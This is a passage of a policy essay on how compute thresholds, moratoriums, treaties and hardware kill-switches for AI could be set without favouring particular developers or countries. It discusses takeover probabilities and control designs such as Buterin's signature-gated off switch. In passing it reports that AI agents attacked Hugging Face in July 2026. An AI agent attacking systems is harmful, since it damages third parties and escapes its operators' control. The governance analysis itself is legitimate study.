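These estimates suggest lowering the threshold, yet much of the pressure on the EU has been to raise it. The two positions reflect different ideas of what the threshold is for. Legislators should lower it as algorithms improve if they want to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, but raise it as the largest training runs grow if they want to cover only the most advanced models.

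The AI Act leaves open whether its compute threshold should rise or fall as AI changes. Under Article 51, as the European Commission reproduces it, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because many ordinary companies can then afford 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could therefore cite the same sentence to support a change in either direction. It would make the change by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. They can extend that period by another three months.

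The Commission had not used this power by 27 July 2026. A year earlier, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported one. Euronews (2025) reported that in November 2025 CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the EU's package of amendments to its digital laws did not raise an "outdated compute threshold". By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a revision, according to Bertuzzi.

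The Commission's caution about raising the threshold avoids one kind of favouritism. Raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations would remove the automatic presumption of systemic risk from every model between the two figures, and the Commission knows many of the companies that would benefit. But leaving the threshold at 10²⁵ also helps some developers and hurts others. A company whose large model is now mediocre keeps its systemic-risk duties unless officials excuse it, while a company that has built a more capable model with compute below the threshold has no such duties unless officials designate it.

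### The computer limit that rose a thousandfold

The United States had similar trouble with a limit on exports of fast computers. In the 1990s exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to countries such as China, India and Russia. According to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, presidents revised the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002. The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold. For China and similar countries it reached 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later.

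Congress had tried to constrain these changes with a law for fiscal year 1998, which required a president who changed the limit to report on whether other countries could supply such computers, all their military uses, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found the reports on the February and August 2000 changes inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the report on the next change inadequate too, as did the 2002 audit for the change after that. An earlier relaxation, in 1996, had relied on a Stanford University study which concluded that the government could no longer control such computers. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the study lacked evidence for that conclusion.

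The 2002 increase began with a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group. The president's report to Congress then predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which approach 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early that year, and it listed ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had done no formal study of foreign suppliers, and its officials explained that industry had made its case informally.

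The government may still have been right to raise the limit. The Register (2001) reported that the Clinton administration had thought the controls ineffective because buyers could get computers elsewhere. GAO itself called them ineffective in 2000 because buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster. Clusters built from ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. The State Department later cited clusters to defend the 2002 increase, although a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster could not match a single fast machine.

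So a fixed limit would have burdened exporters while stopping fewer and fewer military projects. But officials justified raising the limit mainly by what companies sold or expected to sell, and hardly examined what an army could do with the computers. A 10,000-MTOPS computer that could handle a weapons calculation in 1996 could still handle it in 2002. Having to give reasons did little to restrain officials because GAO could criticise the reasons but couldn't block a change. The limit rose again within a year of GAO's 2000 and 2001 reports.

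### Limits that disappeared

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a temporary general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was to apply until the commerce secretary defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the order required the secretary to update regularly. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never completed them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

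The revocation removed the duty from every developer, so it did not obviously favour one over another. But one person could end the rule with a signature, and a company that had spent money on compliance gained nothing from it. If companies expect the next rule to be revoked too, they have a reason to put off complying with it.

Private promises are even easier to change. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

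Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious argument about effectiveness, because a developer that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. By 2026 it knew much more about how close its models were to needing a pause and which rivals would benefit from one. Buterin's fourth rule is aimed at revisions made with that kind of knowledge, even sincere ones.

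Anthropic lists three later versions, 3.1 from 2 April, 3.2 from 29 April and 3.3 from 26 May, so the policy had four versions in about three months. The company links a marked-up comparison for each later version, which makes the edits easy to find. It links none for version 3.0, perhaps because a comparison with a complete rewrite would be hard to read.

### Letting a formula decide

Bitcoin has a rule that adjusts to faster machines without anyone revising it. Miners compete to solve a puzzle, which should take them about ten minutes per block. After every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, the software on each participant's computer recalculates how hard the puzzle should be. If miners took only one week, the difficulty doubles. Mining hardware has become vastly faster since 2009, but the same formula has kept the average time per block close to ten minutes. It works because its input,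 the time the blocks took, is in the public ledger, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

Lawmakers could write a similar formula for a compute threshold. Suppose they start at 10²⁶ FLOP and divide the number by 3 every year to offset better algorithms. After four years the threshold is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and no official has made any decisions about it since the law passed. If efficiency has actually risen by a factor of 6 each year, a model just below the threshold has abilities that would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start, 16 times the intended level. If efficiency has risen by a factor of only 1.8 each year, the threshold covers models with abilities that would have taken 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, about an eighth of the intended level.

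Even the correct average rate would probably be wrong in most years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs are an older design that processes text one piece at a time, and transformers are the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. The gains were also much smaller for models trained with little compute. A constant rate would therefore tighten the limit too fast in quiet years and too slowly after a breakthrough, and its errors would differ between small and large models.

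Lawmakers could instead have an agency measure efficiency every year, but the dispute would then be over the agency's estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates depend on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the agency reports that efficiency has tripled, next year's threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reported tenfold gain would lower it to 10²⁵. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be below the first threshold but above the second, and statisticians could defend either figure. Whoever chose the tests and models for the estimate could therefore decide whether that developer had any duties.

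Epoch AI adds that most of the progress may come from better data, not new algorithms. If so, a developer with exclusive data gets more out of each FLOP than its rivals, and an industry-wide average describes neither well.

Social Security went through a similar change. In 1972 Congress tied benefits to an index of consumer prices so that it would no longer have to vote on each increase. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, and politicians began to argue about how statisticians should account for improvements in products. The index is at least based on prices that anyone can see in a shop, whereas developers often keep their training compute secret.

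A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest known training run would not require measuring efficiency. If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶, and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would be above it. If the leading developer then trained a new model with 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ and the smaller model would fall below it, although it had become no safer. Like the limits on computer exports, this threshold would change with what the industry builds rather than with how dangerous it is. The leading developer could also decide when its rivals' duties ended, by announcing a run or keeping it secret.

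### Dates, delays and large majorities

If a formula can't make every adjustment, lawmakers can still restrict when and how officials revise the threshold. A fixed review schedule stops officials from revising it whenever that would help a friend. But longer gaps between reviews let the limit drift further. If efficiency triples every year, the threshold loosens ninefold between reviews two years apart and 81-fold between reviews four years apart.

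California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Outsiders can then compare the legislature's decision with the department's advice. If the department recommended lowering the threshold and the legislature raised it, for instance, voters could ask legislators to explain the difference.

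Fixed dates also avoid arguments about whether a condition has been met. The EU recently postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators chose dates in December 2027 and August 2028 that do not depend on when technical standards are published. So nobody has to judge whether the standards are ready. But the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties would have begun. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that others saved by betting on a delay.

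A longer gap between a decision and its effect would make such gambling harder. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next election to the House of Representatives, so members can't be sure they are raising their own pay. The computer export rules had a partial delay of this kind. According to GAO, the president raised the licensing limit for countries such as China immediately in August 2000, but the threshold above which exporters had to notify the government in advance didn't rise until the following February.

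For AI, a two-year delay might be long enough for the ranking of the leading companies to change. It would also leave a known danger unaddressed while the threshold could loosen another ninefold. Lawmakers could let stricter limits take effect sooner than looser ones. That would favour caution without favouring any particular company, although a rushed tightening could still target whichever developer was about to begin a large training run.

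Expiry dates force lawmakers to defend a limit again, but they also let its opponents win by doing nothing. Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An expiry date also doesn't always end a rule. When the law behind the computer export limits lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001, presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers. A limit's number can also become outdated before the limit expires. Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill sets a seven-year term, and efficiency that tripled annually would rise about 2,200-fold in that time.

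Requiring a supermajority makes it harder for a narrow majority to rewrite a limit to benefit its friends. But in a chamber of 100 members, a two-thirds rule lets 34 of them block any change. If better algorithms loosen a threshold every year, a company that benefits needs to persuade only those 34 to keep the limit from being tightened. A supermajority rule works better for raising a threshold than for lowering it, because blocking an increase does not stop legislators from tightening the limit as algorithms improve. Developers who think the original number was too low would reasonably object that this makes a mistake harder to correct.

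### Does a fixed procedure count as a fixed rule?

One way to reconcile revision with the fourth rule is to let the number change but keep the procedure for changing it the same. Bitcoin's difficulty passes this test easily because its formula leaves nobody a choice, but most legal procedures do leave one. The American reporting duty stayed in place from 1998 to 2002 while the licensing limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The EU's procedure for amending its threshold has been stable since 2024, but the European Commission says it could use that procedure to adjust the number or add thresholds. A permanent procedure like these satisfies the wording of the fourth rule but not Buterin's reason for it, because the people who revise the number still know whom each choice would help.

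A procedure could come closer by limiting how much a reviser can change at once. With ten developers of different sizes, an official who may pick any threshold can divide them into covered and exempt in 11 ways. If the law lets the official only keep the threshold, divide it by 3 or multiply it by 3, once a year, there are at most three ways each time. Outsiders could easily check that the official had followed this rule, and anyone who wanted to exempt a company far above the threshold would need several years of public increases. But these steps could only just keep pace with efficiency that tripled every year. After an advance as large as the transformer, the threshold might take years to catch up unless lawmakers also let someone make a larger change in an emergency.

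## Who escapes the limits?

A limit can favour those it does not cover, even if its threshold never changes. Governments want to exempt their own armies, powerful states can refuse to sign a treaty that would bind them, and a ban on new data centres does not stop a company from using those it has already built.

### Armies

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion holds "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. If a contractor later sells the same system to a hospital, the Act applies. The Act's separate duties on general-purpose models apply to developers that put a model on the European market, so an army that trained one with 10²⁶ FLOP for its own use would normally have no such duties.

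American rules have similar gaps. California's SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The White House budget office's 2025 rules require federal agencies to test AI before high-impact uses, but exempt national security systems. The Pentagon places some limits on itself. Its directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

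In *d/acc*, Buterin argues that militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI. He thinks armies took frightening risks and made mistakes in biosecurity, and he points to the rapid spread of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza. He expects the default exemption for a government's own forces to extend to companies that work closely with them. He admits that liability, his preferred remedy, doesn't solve this problem because armies are largely above the law.

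The history of biological weapons supports only part of this argument. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, had no exemption for armies. The Soviet Union broke it, and the treaty provided for no inspections that could have detected the violation. Removing a military exemption from an AI law would likewise achieve little unless somebody could check what the army was doing.

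Armies also may not be the most dangerous developers today. Companies train the most capable models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. As long as armies buy their models from companies, a limit on the companies' training runs also limits the models armies can get. This would no longer be true if a government paid for its own secret training run.

There are serious arguments for exempting armies. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Union had little power to regulate it. An enemy would learn how to make a targeting model fail from a public report on its failures. A government that restrains its own army may lose a war to one that doesn't. An exempt organisation can also sometimes regulate itself well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license the Navy's reactors, yet the Navy says it has run them since 1955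 without a reactor accident.

But most of these arguments are better reasons for secrecy than for having no limit. A national law could apply the same threshold to the army as to companies and send the army's test results to an inspector with a security clearance or a closed parliamentary committee. The public would have to take the inspector's word, as it takes the Navy's about reactors, but the government would no longer be exempting itself from its own law.

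### A date that names five countries

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Governments began signing the treaty in July 1968, when everyone knew which five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The definition names none of them, is simple and easy to check, and has never been changed. It does very well by the wording of Buterin's four rules, but it has the same effect as a list of five names, because the deadline had already passed when the treaty opened for signature.

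Some American courts test whether people outside the class a law favours could later enter it. Missouri's Supreme Court did this in *Harris v. Missouri Gaming Commission* (1994), because the state's constitution restricts "special" laws, which favour particular people or places. A town can grow past a population limit, but it can't change its history or geography, so the court treated laws that classify by history or geography as special. An AI law would create an open class if it let any developer with a passing safety test train above 10²⁶ FLOP, but a closed one if it gave this right only to developers that had trained such a model before 2026. The American tiers for chip exports were openly closed, since they simply listed countries.

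India objected to the treaty from the start. Its negotiators complained that countries without the bomb would give up the option of building one and accept inspections, while the five that had it could go on building warheads. India tested its first device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined. In 1998, after a second series of tests, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid" in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. The system is hard to reform because any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear states recognised by the treaty.

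Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reply that it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Countries with no interest in nuclear weapons were more willing to sign, but Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to adjust for this and still found that ratifying the treaty made a country less likely to seek them. Alliances and American pressure also helped, so it is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed. The five countries it allows to keep nuclear weapons would not have signed a ban on their own weapons in 1968, so a treaty with equal limits for all was probably not possible.

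The defence is weaker for AI, because countries can prosper without nuclear weapons but may not be able to prosper without advanced AI. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compares a merely revolutionary AI to the industrial revolution, and recalls what countries outside Europe suffered in the nineteenth century when they faced industrialised opponents. A country that agreed to stay behind in AI might give up much of its future income as well as a weapon.

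### Who would set the limits?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a similar division in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants the United States and its allies to build superintelligence first, with enough of a lead to allow time for safety work, and then offer China a deal from a position of strength. Close democratic allies would join the project. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves.

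This is close to the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that the cut-off has not yet arrived. A future cut-off is fairer in one sense, since China or anyone else could still get there first, but it also rewards everyone for racing towards it. Buterin objected in *d/acc* that the approach could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power.

Under Plan A, in which the United States and China audit each other's chips, the two countries would reach an agreement before superintelligence is built instead of after. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, and existing companies sell the resulting models worldwide. China has a reason to agree because it is behind and would probably lose without the plan, which would let it finish level with the United States.

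Other countries have a smaller part. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in *Introducing Plan A*. They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Alexander adds that including them isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. The plan could still help them a good deal. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), it would make almost all AI research public, and its planners expect this to let dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

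The wealth would be shared very unequally. According to Hamamoto, every American adult would get $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people outside the United States would get an average of $1,200 and $9,000. The ratio of American to foreign shares would grow from about 38 to 1 to about 111 to 1. The planners call this "a concession to political reality" and don't defend it as fair. The dollar amounts are uncertain, and Alexander's introduction puts the 2035 figure for Americans at $1.6 million.

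Two of the observers, Canada and Mongolia, would also take on an unusual risk. Under Plan A, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, so that each government's machines would be where the other could most easily attack or seize them. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to take the Chinese centres, and China would destroy them first. The planners hope this would destroy machines without killing anyone, but Canada would still host a military target under an agreement between two other countries.

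It is unclear how anyone would make decisions under Plan A. A reply titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to reveal and destroy computing power but contains no decision procedures. If nobody knows who decides whether to raise the ceiling, or on what evidence, observers cannot tell whether a decision to raise it is a safety judgement or a favour between the two governments.

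Plan S is the AI Futures Project's name for a halt to progress at the frontier that lasts at least several years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty with a similar purpose, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and tracks chips to enforce the ban. People could keep using today's safe applications. MIRI's researchers accept that the treaty would give up the American lead, put secrets at risk during verification and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

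The treaty would cap training compute at the same level for everyone, so it comes closer than Aschenbrenner's proposal to the equal footing that Buterin asked for. But the best existing models took far more compute to train than the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If a company could keep selling a model that took 10²⁶, a newcomer would have to compete using at most a hundredth of that compute. The cap would thus favor developers who had already trained large models, much as the 1967 cutoff favored countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. The coalition could reduce the unfairness by making the owners license their existing models to everyone on the same terms. Other countries could refuse to join, but they would have trouble getting chips, because a coalition with both powers in it would control most of the supply.

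Plan C relies on companies. Alexander defended it in November 2026 in a post against SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), his name for the view that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously should stop even if nobody else does. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains, Alexander uses "Plan C" for every approach that doesn't aim at a global pause, whereas the AI Futures Project uses it more narrowly, for a plan in which a leading laboratory uses part of its lead to work on safety.

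In Buterin's summary of Alexander's version, companies that care about safety widen their lead over those that don't. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then work to make one AI as safe as possible and release it just before the others catch up. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that the leaders would seek a worldwide halt, but in Buterin's summary only the safety-minded companies pause.

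Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his criticism. He argues that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and that Plan C does the opposite. He equates it with openly calling for American dominance, since both rest on the idea that "we are the good guys" and must therefore get there first. According to EconoTimes, he warned that if several laboratories adopted the plan, each would start to see a competitor's speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. He also complained that the leading laboratories' plans for sharing wealth focus on their own countries and contain nothing that other countries could enforce.

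Buterin's older standard leads to the same conclusion. An outsider can't check which companies care enough about safety, and Plan C lets the companies decide this for themselves. The plan is supposed to win the AI race, but it would produce that race if five laboratories each believed that they were careful and the other four were reckless, because all five would have the same reason to speed up.

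Alexander's best reply is that Plan C may be the only option left. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks a global pause would be better but probably won't happen, so Plan C works in a large share of the futures that go well. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of the post but considers this its strongest point.

The AI Futures Project's estimates, which Hamamoto reports, give Alexander some support. Eli Lifland, one of the planners, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A, 40% under Plan C and 45% under a version of Plan C with domestic regulation. Five of the planners give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, compared with 10% to 20% for Plan C and 8% to 25% for the regulated version. At the midpoints of these ranges, Plan A contributes 0.09 × 0.72, or about 6.5 percentage points, to the chance of avoiding a takeover, and the two versions of Plan C together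 contribute about 13 points. Lifland says he is very unsure of his figures, but someone who accepts these estimates could think Plan A is much better and still want to prepare for Plan C.

| Proposal | What other countries would get | What they would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's | Close allies get a place in the project, others get peaceful benefits | Whether to accept terms from the United States and its allies |
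| Plan A | Data centres, access to models, a small share of the wealth | Whether to take part, with almost no vote afterwards |
| MIRI's treaty | Continued use of today's safe applications | Whether to join a coalition led by the United States and China |
| Plan C | Whatever the leading companies or their government choose to share | Nothing |

In *AI 2040*'s account of Plan C, six countries including India, Japan and France press for an agreement that would let countries like them run their own frontier projects. The effort fails because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

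### Stopping with the leaders in front

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Ballotpedia counted 28 that would limit building through bans or moratoriums if passed (cited in Frances, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders then called for a national moratorium.

Bans on new data centres usually exempt existing ones, just as zoning law tends to exempt buildings that were legal when they were built. Suppose one company owns a million chips, a rival owns 100,000, and a start-up owns none. If all building stops, the first company keeps ten times as many chips as the second, and the start-up has to rent chips. Scarcity would also raise the rent. If each chip earned an extra dollar an hour, the company with a million would collect about $8.8 billion more a year. New York City created a similar privilege in 1937 when it capped the number of taxis,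 and by 2014 a single taxi permit had sold for more than $1 million.

The largest company doesn't always gain from a halt, however. If it had planned to grow to 4 million chips and its rival to 200,000, the halt keeps the ratio at 10 to 1 when it would have risen to 20 to 1. If they had planned to reach 2 million and 500,000, the halt prevents the ratio from falling to 4 to 1. The start-up is clearly worse off either way, but whether a halt favours the largest company or its rival depends on what each would have built.

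Five days after the vote, Buterin defended the movement against data centres from what he called a "strong emotional reaction". He gave qualified support to a slowdown and said that even if it was a mistake, it would be no worse than at least ten other political mistakes. Frances reports that he estimated better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years, or probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. He also argued that a one-year delay in AI would delay science by much less than a year, because research depends on many other things.

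Buterin's estimate of the delay is plausible if algorithms triple in efficiency every year and builders would otherwise have expanded data centres ninefold in two years. Today's data centres would then do 81 times as much in four years, while the larger ones would reach that level in two (9 × 3² = 81), so a halt would cause a two-year delay. But researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, so a halt might slow them too. If efficiency only doubled each year, today's data centres would need about 5.2 years to match what the larger ones could do in two, and the delay would be about 3.2 years. A longer delay would give people more time to prepare for cyberattacks and engineered diseases, but its downsides would be greater than Buterin suggests, and it would prolong any advantage the leaders have.

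Local bans on data centres will probably do little to slow AI, because a developer can build in the next county. They may still be reasonable, since residents who worry about noise, water and electricity bills don't need to slow AI worldwide, and a ban on every new data centre in a county favours no builder. A national moratorium would have more effect, but it would also protect the owners of existing data centres far more, since nobody could get around it without leaving the country.

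Lawmakers could limit the chips in use instead of limiting new buildings. If every owner had to switch off 20% of its chips, a company with a million would lose 200,000 and one with 100,000 would lose 20,000, so the larger company would still have ten times as many. A maximum of 500,000 chips per company would halve the larger company's total without affecting the smaller one. An annual auction of permits to run chips would let newcomers in, though the richest bidders would probably win most of them. In its carbon market, the EU initially gave power companies most of their emission permits free, based on past emissions, but the companies raised their prices anyway and kept the profit. Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits.

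### Can an unequal bargain become fair enough?

Some unequal agreements have lasted because the disadvantaged countries consented to them. The UN Charter gives five named countries a permanent seat on the Security Council and a veto. Smaller countries objected at the San Francisco conference in 1945, but they signed after the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had torn up the Charter, and tore up his own copy.

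That kind of consent shows only that a country prefers the agreement to the alternative. Suppose a country expects a payoff of 1 from an unrestrained AI race, 2 from an unequal treaty and 3 from an equal one. If the powerful states offer only the unequal treaty, the country will accept it and still have a grievance. Its signature may make the treaty legitimate in Buterin's descriptive sense, since other countries will expect it to comply, but does not make the terms neutral.

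Compensation can help if weaker countries can rely on getting it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them a right to peaceful nuclear technology. In 2008, the main exporters of nuclear goods exempted India from their restrictions, although it had never signed the treaty. Countries that had given up the bomb could see India get much of the same reward while keeping its weapons.

Under Plan A, a country would receive most of the money years after accepting the limits. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the planners themselves estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. If that risk is spread evenly, the chance is about 28% in the first five years. A country that gave up its AI project in 2030 in return for payments in 2035 would face that risk. It would do better to ask for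 payment in advance, or for data centres that it controlled.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also promised later equality, since it obliges its members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. But it sets no deadline and no penalty. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000, mostly because Washington and Moscow made separate agreements. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

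The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, handled inequality better. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years, and richer countries later set up a fund to pay for the change. This unequal rule favoured the countries that had done least to cause the problem, and a country lost the privilege if its use rose above the limit. Every member of the UN has ratified the protocol, and it has nearly eliminated the worst of the chemicals. Cheap substitutes made this much easier, but there is no such substitute for advanced AI.

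An AI treaty could copy the end date. If it let leading countries run larger models than others, that right could lapse after five years unless most of the disadvantaged countries voted to extend it. Those countries could then refuse if the leaders had not shared what they promised. The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead gives the power to its five favoured members, each of which can block an amendment.

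Such a vote is useful only while the disadvantaged countries can still make the leaders obey it. Plan A is meant to preserve that power for a decade by putting each of the two powers' machines where the other can destroy them, though the observers would have to rely on those powers to use the threat on their behalf. Under Aschenbrenner's proposal or Plan C, sharing would begin only after the leader had built superintelligence, and by then other countries might be unable to make the leader share as promised.

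## Which proposed limits come closest to passing?

Vitalik Buterin and the AI Futures Project have each proposed a limit that would give governments little room to favor allies or punish opponents. Buterin would build a worldwide off switch into AI hardware. The AI Futures Project would cap the share of a company's computing power that can be spent on making models more capable. Liability and taxes are older ways to apply one rule to everyone, but they let developers decide how much risky work is worth paying for.

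### An off switch in the hardware

In *d/acc*, Buterin says he would support the hardware pause if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The goal is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks one year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

Manufacturers would put a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into home computers. Once a week, the chip would check for three digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Each signature would come from a different major international body, at least one of which would have no military ties. The hardware would run for another week if the chip found all three signatures, and would otherwise stop.

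Under Buterin's scheme, the signatures would not be tied to any particular machine. The same three signatures would unlock a company's servers in Texas and an army's in Siberia, so the three bodies couldn't keep one running and stop the other. A government that orders a shutdown by law can exempt its own army, but to do so here it would need hardware built without the trusted chip.

The three bodies could still sign as usual but secretly give the codes to one favoured government. Buterin suggests that the hardware could optionally also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. If the goal is neutrality, this proof should be mandatory, because without it the bodies could choose who receives the codes.

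Buterin's design is more neutral than the one the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes in *How to not build AGI*, because it is cruder. Aguirre's secure chips do only as much training as a "governor" has licensed a user to do, or shut down outside approved locations. This slightly different hardware would allow a lot of favouritism, because a governor could refuse one customer's next licence and renew everyone else's.

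Coinlive reports that a user of X called the pause naive because nobody would enforce it with an army. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but thought it easier than other pauses, because governments would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began, and a cheat would have to spend months manufacturing new hardware instead of secretly flipping a few switches. This is a good answer to last-minute cheating, but it's less convincing about an army that orders its own chips years ahead, which only inspections of factories and data centres could reveal.

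Somebody also has to choose the three bodies. If one of them were the UN Security Council, any of five countries could veto its signature. If manufacturers fix the keys permanently, nobody can replace a body that dissolves or falls under one country's control. But anyone who can replace the keys has more power than any of the three bodies.

Any one body could stop all the covered hardware by withholding its signature, which makes a pause easy to start, even by accident. If each body independently misses 1% of its weekly deadlines, at least one will miss in about 3% of weeks, causing roughly three worldwide stoppages every two years. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce this to about one stoppage in 65 years, but two bodies could then overrule a third that had noticed a real danger. A body could also use its veto for blackmail, demanding a share of the roughly $6.7 billion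 a week that twenty million chips would earn if each rented for $2 an hour.

Although the three bodies can't single out a developer, they can still favour one by choosing when a pause starts. If one developer will finish a training run on Friday and its rival the following Tuesday, a pause that starts on Monday interrupts only the rival's run. Buterin suggests pausing after warning signs that an AI close to superintelligence risks catastrophic damage, which leaves a lot to judgement. A published trigger would reduce the suspicion that the bodies timed a pause to favour one developer.

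The biggest practical problem is that existing chips lack the device. If the world's AI compute triples every year and every new chip has the device, older chips will still supply more than 10% of the total for about two years, and more than 1% for about four. If compute only doubles each year, those periods are 3.3 and 6.6 years. Governments could order the owners of older chips to switch them off, but the order could include the exemptions that Buterin wants to avoid. Without such an order, those owners would have almost the only large machines still running during a pause, and could charge very high prices to use them.

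Buterin regards the pause as a stopgap because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now.

### A cap on research

The AI Futures Project's plan leaves the chips running and limits what companies do with them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would have each company log every job on its chips and classify it by whether it helps make models more capable. Training, experiments with algorithms, producing training data and using AI assistants for any of these would count. An independent auditor would verify the totals, and the company would publish them. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. It then moves most of the capabilities compute to serving customers, safety research and monitoring for misuse.

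Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to prepare something more durable, such as Plan A. They say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

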